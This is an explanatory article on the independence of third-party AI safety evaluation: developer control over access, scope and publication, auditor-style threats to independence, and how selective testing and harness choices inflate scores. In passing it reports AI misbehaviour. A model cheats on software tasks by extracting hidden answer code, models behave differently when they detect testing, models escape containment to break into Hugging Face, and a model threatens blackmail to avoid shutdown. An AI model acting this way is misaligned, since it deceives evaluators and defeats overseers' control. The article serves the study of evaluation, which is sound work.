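# Independence of third-party AI safety evaluation: selective testing, withheld results and the conditions for credible findings

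## Who tests frontier AI models, and on whose invitation

In third-party AI safety evaluation, organisations outside the company that trained an AI model test the model and inspect the safety practices around it. They mostly evaluate "frontier" models, the most capable at a given time. A small number of companies develop these models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Developers also test their own models. Outside evaluators check some of that work and bring specialist knowledge that a developer may lack. In most cases, they need the developer's agreement before they can start.

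An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If testing shows that a model is good at hacking, the developer may make it decline hacking requests from the general public. If the model lies or does things nobody assigned it, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

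### One evaluation from question to finding

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It wanted to know whether Sol was capable enough at software and research work to pose that kind of danger, for instance by automating AI research altogether. METR's usual measure is the "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that this does not measure how long the model runs.

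OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint, the last of the many versions of a model that a developer saves during training. METR also got a second version labeled "railfree", a name that suggests fewer safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text the model generates while working toward an answer.

METR then ran Sol on its suite of software tasks. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to a harness, a program that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Elicitation is the work of improving the harness, prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its own harness, Codex, which should help with elicitation.

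The scores depended on how METR treated cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested on its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, well outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding them leaves several of the informative long tasks without data and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

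METR published the findings on its own website after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had reviewed and approved the text. Developers also publish outside testers' results in system cards, the reports released with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. NPR notes that system cards can include little detail about how the testers reached their results.

Even a clean score would have been limited evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about a model's behavior outside the test settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Mallen nevertheless thinks evaluations have produced fairly strong evidence on at least one point: when current systems game a task, they do not do so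 to pursue a long-term goal beyond it.

### Who does the testing

The developer's own staff are the first to test a frontier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the company's flagship model on 3 September, is a current example of a developer reporting on its own product. Six days later, OpenAI revised the card's section on alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

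A developer can also hire a contractor. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would bring in staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic pays for this work directly.

Rival companies have the expertise and computing power to test each other's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2025. Foxxe Labs' *Major AI Labs Begin Cross-Evaluating Safety Measures as Model Awareness Issues Emerge* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did as well as or better than Anthropic's models on alignment tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed worrying behaviour in misuse scenarios. This is a secondary account of an exercise more than a year old, on models OpenAI has long since replaced, so it provides little evidence about whether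 rivals would test each other regularly.

Nonprofits do much of the outside testing that the public hears about. Besides METR, they include SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. In April 2026, SecureBio had eight days of access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off. It found that the model beat every human expert score on its tests of biological knowledge. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment. METR accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access.

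Government institutes also test frontier models, the most prominent being the UK AI Security Institute. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records one case in which the UK institute received an early snapshot of a model on 22 September 2025. It looked for misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation, and changed key features of the test environment to see which of them produced the behaviour.

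### Which decisions the developer controls

Before release, a model normally exists only on systems that its developer controls, so the developer decides whether outsiders can test it and which version they get. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done with no company involvement, all cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese developers release for anyone to download.

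Evaluators can ask for particular versions of a model. SecureBio requests snapshots as close as possible to what the public will use, plus others without safety filters or safety training, since a determined user may find a way around those. For Sol it received a "representative launch candidate" and the railfree variant, according to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. If a developer refuses, SecureBio can do little more than decline the work or state in its report that its access was insufficient. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in AI systems that deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late for dangers that arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally. There are now exceptions.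 METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on risks across the industry, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

It is harder to say who chooses which risks are tested. Evaluators specialise, so a developer that picks an evaluator has largely picked the risk as well. The Future of Life Institute lists SecureBio for biology, Pattern Labs for network attacks, METR for sabotage and the automation of AI research, and Apollo for covert and deceptive actions. A developer that invites only SecureBio and Pattern Labs will have no outside findings on deception to learn from or publish. An evaluator has more say over what to test within its field. METR chose to concentrate on Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment because it judged that capability still mainly limits the danger from current models.

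Evaluators usually choose the test, and the better-established ones guard their right to do so. SecureBio controls its methods and holds back a set of tasks that no outside party sees. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the hidden ones, the shared ones may have leaked into its training. It is less clear who decides on elicitation, because the developer knows best which tools and settings suit its model, and the evaluator has to rely on the developer for some of that knowledge.

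Developers decide how much time outside evaluators get, and they give them little. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess Astra. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, then received only four. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. In the same report, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said this is because the companies "have all the bargaining power".

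The evaluator scores the test and interprets the score. The developer then decides whether the score is bad enough to matter, usually against a threshold it wrote itself. METR concluded, among other things, that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on which capabilities call for extra protection. OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and launched it with stronger protections. A developer may also influence who evaluates its models. Under the agreements OpenAI announced in November 2026, it can in many cases approve each member of an outside team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

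Evaluators and developers both publish findings, and the developer usually has a right to review what the evaluator publishes. In the arrangements that the Future of Life Institute describes, evaluators could publish independently after the developer had reviewed and possibly redacted the text, and the developer wrote its own summary of their main findings. The developer largely decides what goes into that summary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, under which a developer would disclose what each test measures, how it was conducted and how the results informed the developer's decisions.

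The developer usually controls which model version is tested and for how long, strongly influences which risks are examined, decides what the results mean for release, and can review what is published. The evaluator usually controls the test and the scoring.

This division leaves room for two failures. Selective testing means choosing tests, conditions or model versions for the results they are likely to produce or have already produced. Withholding means not publishing a result, or not disclosing that a test took place. Either can mislead readers without a false statement. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure for Sol, with an accurate account of its standard scoring rule, readers would not have known that the same runs could also yield 71 hours or more than 270. The most flattering figure also depends on the company's aim. A company selling Sol to programmers might prefer the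 highest, while one arguing that Sol is safe to release would prefer the lowest.

### The demand of 2026 and the size of the sector

Few people outside the industry took an interest in third-party evaluation until the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped containment during a test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that disclosures of similar incidents followed, including one involving an Australian government website, and that California later sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general counted as 80 cases of "loss of control".

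In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. That month the largest American developers also signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside assessment. By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI named four research organisations as its assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire.

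The sector that has to meet this demand is tiny. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent checks on AI, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR began in 2022 as one person, Beth Barnes, who had just left OpenAI. It had 20 employees in March 2024, when Time published *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands.

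Evaluators are now raising money quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, CNBC reported, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures are not quite comparable because commitments are promises. Vals AI, a for-profit start-up that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round. Mueller and Donoughe's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. New organizations are also appearing. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the January launch of AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes the auditing of AI companies. Its head, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI.

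The leading developers have each raised tens of billions of dollars, so METR's $71 million is less than one per cent of any one developer's funding. Staff may be a tighter limit than money. METR sent two employees and a contractor to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and it has since taken on assessments inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

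## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is independent to the extent that the developer cannot influence the scope of its work, its method, its judgement or what it publishes. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others. METR, for example, controlled the method and conclusions of its Sol assessment, but OpenAI chose the model versions and approved the text.

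An evaluator can be external, competent or honest without being independent, though people easily confuse these qualities with independence. An external evaluator may get most of its income from the developer. A competent one may have gained its expertise by working closely with the developer for years. An honest one may write an accurate report that the developer then withholds.

An evaluator can also be independent without being neutral. METR believes that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and it wants the world to have early warning. That belief gives OpenAI no influence over METR, so it doesn't compromise METR's independence, but it could still distort METR's work. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised the tests that researchers use to look for "scheming", in which an AI model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Many of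 these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* An evaluator that expects danger could make all of these mistakes without any influence from a developer.

### The auditors' version

Financial auditors have worked on this problem for much longer than AI evaluators. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence of mind, also known as independence in fact, means that nothing compromises the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a "reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that the auditor's judgement was probably compromised. This hypothetical person need not be an accountant, but understands the work well enough to judge it and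 weighs every relevant fact the auditor knew or should have known. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), explains that independence of mind is not enough. Investors cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, but they can find out about a shareholding or a consulting contract.

IESBA sorts the dangers into five "threats", and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

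A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest could sway the evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate its models, and the two companies also run a joint business group. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation contract if its evaluation is harsh.

Self-review is the risk that assessors will not properly question their own earlier work. In IFAC's example, an audit firm's advisers helped plan an expansion that its auditors must now examine. METR prototyped an approach in which developers add safeguards as their models reach measured levels of capability. It also helped propose the safety policies that most major developers have since adopted, according to METR's *Careers* page. When METR compared Sol with a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, it was applying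 a type of policy it had helped introduce. This is a mild case because OpenAI wrote the threshold itself, but METR might still be slower than an evaluator without that history to conclude that such thresholds are a poor way to manage risk.

An advocacy threat arises when an evaluator promotes a client's position to the point that the evaluator's objectivity suffers. This would happen if OpenAI hired an evaluator to defend it in California's lawsuit and then asked the same evaluator to test its next model.

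Familiarity threatens independence by making an evaluator too sympathetic to people it knows well. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how staff move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, which Bak-Coleman counts among the supposedly independent groups, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Embedded evaluation will probably increase this threat, because evaluators will spend months beside the people whose work they assess.

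Intimidation covers actual and perceived pressure, and it can reach an evaluator through its sources. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive company information. Whichever account is right, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

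IESBA requires an accountant who finds a serious threat to remove its cause, reduce it with safeguards or turn down the work. No safeguard is good enough for some threats, so the international standards forbid auditors to hold a financial interest in an audit client. METR likewise flatly refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. Turning down work is harder in AI evaluation than in accounting because the field is so small that often nobody else is available at short notice.

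METR has a written test for the appearance of a conflict of interest, which Bak-Coleman quotes. METR lists every potential conflict among the staff working on a risk assessment, along with what each of them contributed. It then asks whether a reasonable person with no connection to METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if the whole list were public. For example, most readers would probably not mind if a former OpenAI employee only drew the charts for an assessment of an OpenAI model, but more of them would mind if she decided whether the model was dangerous. METR tries to mitigate the conflicts it finds and says it will disclose any that remain.

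The test has two weaknesses. The first is that METR has to imagine the reasonable person, and may imagine someone lenient. Bak-Coleman asks readers to picture oil companies in place of AI companies, with the same investors and charities backing the inspectors, and doubts that anyone would call those inspectors independent. He does not show that any of the ties he documents changed a finding, but his complaint is partly about appearance, and the ties are enough to support that part. The second weakness is that the test covers only conflicts of interest among staff. OpenAI's approval of the Sol text was not a conflict for any METR employee, so METR could have passed its own test with that arrangement in place.

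### The argument for independence

If the developer gains from a good result and controls the evidence, and readers cannot check the result for themselves, a favourable report should persuade them only to the extent that an unfavourable one could have appeared instead.

A simple calculation shows how much an evaluator's independence matters. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and an evaluator reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. After a favourable report, a reader should be 90% confident that the model is safe. Now suppose the developer can turn half of all unfavourable reports into favourable ones, perhaps by steering the evaluator towards easier tests. A safe model then gets a favourable report 95% of the time and a dangerous one 55% of the time, so the reader's confidence should fall to about 63%. If the developer can make every unfavourable report favourable,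 the reader's confidence should stay at the initial 50%. If the developer suppresses bad reports instead of changing them, readers may learn something from the absence of a report, but only if they knew that a test was under way.

The premise that developers gain from good results is mostly right. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. A bad result can also delay a product. But developers sometimes publish bad news about themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic publicised an experiment in which its model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to stop him from shutting it down. Companies can benefit from a reputation for candour, and they need accurate internal results to fix faults. The premise therefore applies more to the results developers publish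 than to those they seek for internal use.

Developers have the most control over the evidence before they release a model. After release, anyone with an account can test the public version, but only the developer can switch off its filters or share the model's private reasoning. Developers may also control what evaluators can quote. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property.

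Readers can repeat some tests themselves once a model is released, but by then the developer has already decided to release it. They also often lack the details needed to check a result. The STREAM reporting standard is partly meant to help outsiders identify whether a report contains enough detail to judge a test's rigour. Full details would not settle everything, however. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively.

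Reputation and the law probably deter developers from outright lies. A company caught hiding a danger could lose customers, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation of the industry. But these pressures work only if somebody discovers what the company hid, and the third premise is that outsiders usually cannot. They are also weaker against selective testing, because a prosecutor would have to show that a set of accurate statements left a misleading impression. Liability may even discourage testing. A plaintiff could use an unfavourable report in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company against commissioning an evaluation.

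The objection that insiders know more is harder to answer. They know how to get the best performance out of a model, and they can watch it throughout training. An independent evaluator without the kind of setup guide that OpenAI gave METR could reach the wrong verdict. Outsiders have some knowledge that a developer lacks, particularly in specialised fields such as biology. Still, the objection is mainly a reason to give outsiders more access and more help from the developer's employees. Insiders' greater knowledge does not make a developer's report about itself more persuasive to people who cannot check it.

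### The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026 a coalition of evaluators tried to spell out what embedded evaluation would need to be credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter to all frontier AI companies, with five conditions:

1. Evaluators are meaningfully independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. At a minimum, no frontier company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and none of their pay depends on what they find.
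2. Each company embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks. It encourages them to share where they disagree with one another or with its employees.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Before publication the company gets a time-limited chance to redact, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
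4. The company does not retaliate, in court or otherwise, when evaluators choose reasonable methods and reach unflattering conclusions. Their funding is secure even then.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. Exceptions protect the data of customers and other third parties.

These conditions address scope, method, judgement and publication, but they leave an important gap because the company still chooses its evaluator. Experts told Reuters that this is a concern, since Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers. The letter also allows a developer to pay its evaluator, provided the payment does not depend on the findings.

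More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of Transluce and Vals AI and staff from METR and SecureBio. These organisations could gain work if companies accept the conditions, and the rule against other significant business with a client would exclude some of the consulting firms that compete with them. That is a reason to read the rule closely, although auditors have long treated such business as a threat to independence.

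The signatories say their list is incomplete. They want enforceable standards and offer AEF-1 as one model. They also want embedded evaluation to supplement, rather than replace, public transparency and wider access for other researchers.

### When the evaluator is a rival

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in June and early July 2025, each using its own internal safety tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic chose the tests and the four OpenAI models. An agent built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with those models, and Claude also scored the results, in nearly all cases without knowing which model it was scoring. OpenAI relaxed some of its safety filters for the exercise. The companies exchanged results before publishing to avoid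 major misunderstandings, and both published on the same day in August.

Anthropic and OpenAI's tests of each other's models were more independent in scope, method and judgement than most outside testing. But a rival has its own interest in the results, since Anthropic might win customers if OpenAI's models looked dangerous. Both companies still reported results that favoured the other. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 favourably, and OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was the best of all the models at following system instructions when a user's message conflicted with them, although it was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Readers can give a rival's praise more weight than its criticism, because praise goes against the rival's commercial interest.

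The companies' tests of each other's models also had technical problems. Anthropic ran most of its tests through a harness built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's software did not fully support it. OpenAI's tests had a bias that may have made Claude look better. One of them reused prompts that human testers had found by attacking OpenAI's models, so it could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

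Rivals may also go easy on each other, since each company knew that the other was about to publish findings on its models. Bowman and colleagues concluded that no model from either developer was "egregiously misaligned". That may well be true, but a sceptical reader could reasonably question a conclusion that suited both companies. Neither company had any right to continue testing the other's models. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use, though both companies said that this was unrelated to the exercise. Under the Forum's first condition, neither company could serve as the other's embedded evaluator.

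### When the evaluator is a government institute

In its account of the exercise, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes as examples of independent evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute avoids some of the threats to independence that auditors face. Taxpayers fund it, so it does not need a developer's fees. Its 2025 criticism of scheming tests suggests that it is willing to tell influential researchers their work is poor. But that criticism was welcome in parts of the industry. Transformer quotes a Google DeepMind employee, Séb Krier, making a similar complaint about most scheming papers. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether the institute would publish something that a developer badly wanted to keep quiet.

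If developers provide unreleased models voluntarily, the institute's independence is limited because it can test them only while each developer keeps agreeing. Even without a threat, staff who hope to see the next model can work out that a harsh report on the current one might lose them access, and IESBA counts such perceived pressure as intimidation. A developer could also complain to ministers, who may want its investment. The institute can probably judge more freely than a contractor on the developer's payroll, but it depends as much as METR does on the developer's goodwill for access to unreleased models. A legal right of access would end that dependence, though the institute would still answer to its own government.

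## Choosing the tests that give the wanted answer

An evaluator can be free of every threat on the auditors' list and still publish a misleading report, because the answer may depend on which tests it runs and how. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model would be of little use to someone making a biological weapon. At least seven choices could help:

- Risk. The developer invites biologists to test the model but nobody who looks for deception, where it expects a worse result.
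- Test. It picks questions so hard that even a dangerous model would fail most of them.
- Model version. It supplies only the public version, with the filters on.
- Elicitation effort. The testers use plain prompts, no tools and one attempt per question.
- Scoring rule. They mark an answer wrong unless every step is right, though a partly correct answer might still help an attacker.
- Pass mark. The developer sees a score of 58% and then decides that only 60% would be a cause for concern.
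- Stopping point. It ends the testing while the results look good. A model that gives dangerous help in 10% of attempts has a 59% chance of giving none in five attempts, but only a 0.5% chance in fifty.

Each choice can also have an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of time, so a reader who sees only the finished report often cannot tell whether anyone made the choice to get the wanted result.

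### Selection before and after the results

A developer that selects tests before anyone has a result has to predict how the model will do on them. The prediction is usually informed, since its staff have worked with the model for months. This kind of selection leaves little trace because the evaluator runs every test on its list and publishes every score, so the only tests missing from the report are those nobody ran.

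A tester who wants a particular answer can run many tests and report only the favourable ones. This depends less on luck than choosing the tests beforehand, but it leaves unpublished results that somebody may later find or disclose.

A developer can combine selective testing with withheld results by running ten tests in-house and then inviting an outside evaluator to repeat the three that went well. The evaluator can still truthfully say that it chose its own method and published everything it found.

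### How far selection can distort a result

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten tests, and the results are statistically independent. If the evaluator names three tests in advance, the model's chance of passing all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the developer runs all ten and then picks three to report, it needs only three passes among the ten, so it can report three passes out of three in all but about one case in 13,000.

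Weaker models benefit even more:

| Chance of passing each test | Passes all of three tests fixed in advance | Gets at least three passes among ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | more than 99.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 95% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 62% |

With fixed tests, the 80% model is about four times as likely as the 50% model to pass all three, so three passes are good evidence that a model is the better one. When the developer chooses which three of ten results to report, the two models are almost equally likely to produce three passes, so a reader learns almost nothing from them, even though every reported pass is genuine. Real tests are rarely independent, since a model that passes one hacking test will probably pass a similar one. This overlap gives the developer less variety to choose from but doesn't remove the problem.

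Numerical scores inflate in a similar way. Suppose a developer has *n* equally good variants of a model, tests each of them once and reports the best score. The scores differ only by luck. If the luck follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected best score lies above the true value by

*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x*

standard deviations. Here φ(*x*) is the density of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a score falls below *x*. Any of the *n* variants could come top, and one with score *x* does so only if the other *n* − 1 all score lower. The result is about 0.56 standard deviations for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. On a benchmark where luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, a company that reports the best of ten identical models should expect to gain about 15 points for nothing.

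### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by how much people like their answers. The selection problem is the same as in safety testing, although the leaderboard doesn't measure safety. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for its opponents' strength. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their contests.

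In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a random sample of contests from the first three months of 2025 to identify unnamed models that companies were testing in private. They counted 27 from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A company could see the scores of all its variants, release the one it preferred and never mention the rest.

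To measure the advantage this gave, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model under different names, without telling the site's operators that the models were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The team then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

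Several members of the team work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of their models to voters less often than competing commercial models. They have a stake in the result, but the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for a rival or critic to repeat.

The paper's simulation is less convincing. The gain from testing ten private variants is roughly 100 points in a summary, but the fuller text reports about 50 points for twenty. The two figures cannot come from the same assumptions, because testing more variants cannot lower the expected best score.

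LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gain depended on a spread between variants that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. It added that any provider could test variants if the site had capacity, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were statistically indistinguishable.

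That last point is correct but doesn't answer the criticism. Identical copies should have overlapping intervals, but a company can still publish only the luckier copy. The intervals do help to settle the size of the effect. They extended roughly 21 points either side of the score, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if they are the usual 95% intervals. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 16 points too high, much closer to LMArena's figure than to 100. LMArena has a stronger case when the variants really differ. Choosing the best of those finds a better model as well as a luckier one, and a company may reasonably release its best model.

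A separate dispute concerned the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had put on the public leaderboard. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that Meta had customised this version to suit human preferences and should have made that clearer. Voters had therefore ranked a different model from the one that people could download.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private variants each provider could test, perhaps to three at a time. The site, now called Arena, adopted milder rules. Under the policy that Arena updated on 30 April 2026, a score based on votes from before a model's release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test. A company that offers a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same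 model to the public. But companies can still test several anonymous variants, withdraw any of them and receive the results privately. New votes should gradually reduce the effect of luck on a published score, though readers still can't see how many variants a company discarded.

### Defensible choices that change the score

Evaluators can sometimes run or score a test in several reasonable ways that give very different results. METR calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs, changing only how it treated cheating, and they ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

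Counting cheating as failure measures how much work the model can do within the rules, while counting it as success measures how often the model produces the required output by any means, which may interest someone who fears a model that ignores rules. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* also notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks represent 16 hours of work or more, so reclassifying a handful of runs can change the estimate substantially.

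METR disclosed all this. It protected readers by applying its existing standard rule for cheating, rather than inventing one to suit Sol, and by publishing the results of the alternatives. The choice of rule affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind the newer Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

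GPT-6 Astra's two scores in September 2026 also came from an open choice, between two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. These features mattered more than how hard the model reasoned. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

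OpenAI had argued for such settings before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that Sol's low scores had puzzled staff, and that Sol did much better when the harness kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. This was legitimate elicitation, and OpenAI disclosed it, but it also shows how selection can occur without dishonesty. Developers are more likely to look for faults in a test when the score disappoints them, so they tend to correct the errors that lowered their scores.

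According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. ARC Prize published scores from both harnesses at every reasoning level and will report both, clearly labelled, from now on. For a safety evaluation, the higher score generally matters more because someone misusing the model would have access to the same tools.

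Labels on scores don't help if people leave them out when quoting the scores. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited a score of 99.9% as evidence that Astra had reached the top of the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, then compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, Standard. The comparison implied that Astra's score was nearly thirteen times Sol's, but on the Standard harness it was about eight times Sol's.

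### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during the official emissions test, so the company did not need to choose a favourable one. In the laboratory test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, software in the cars monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. These readings closely tracked the official procedure, so the software could detect a test and turn the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces the limits.

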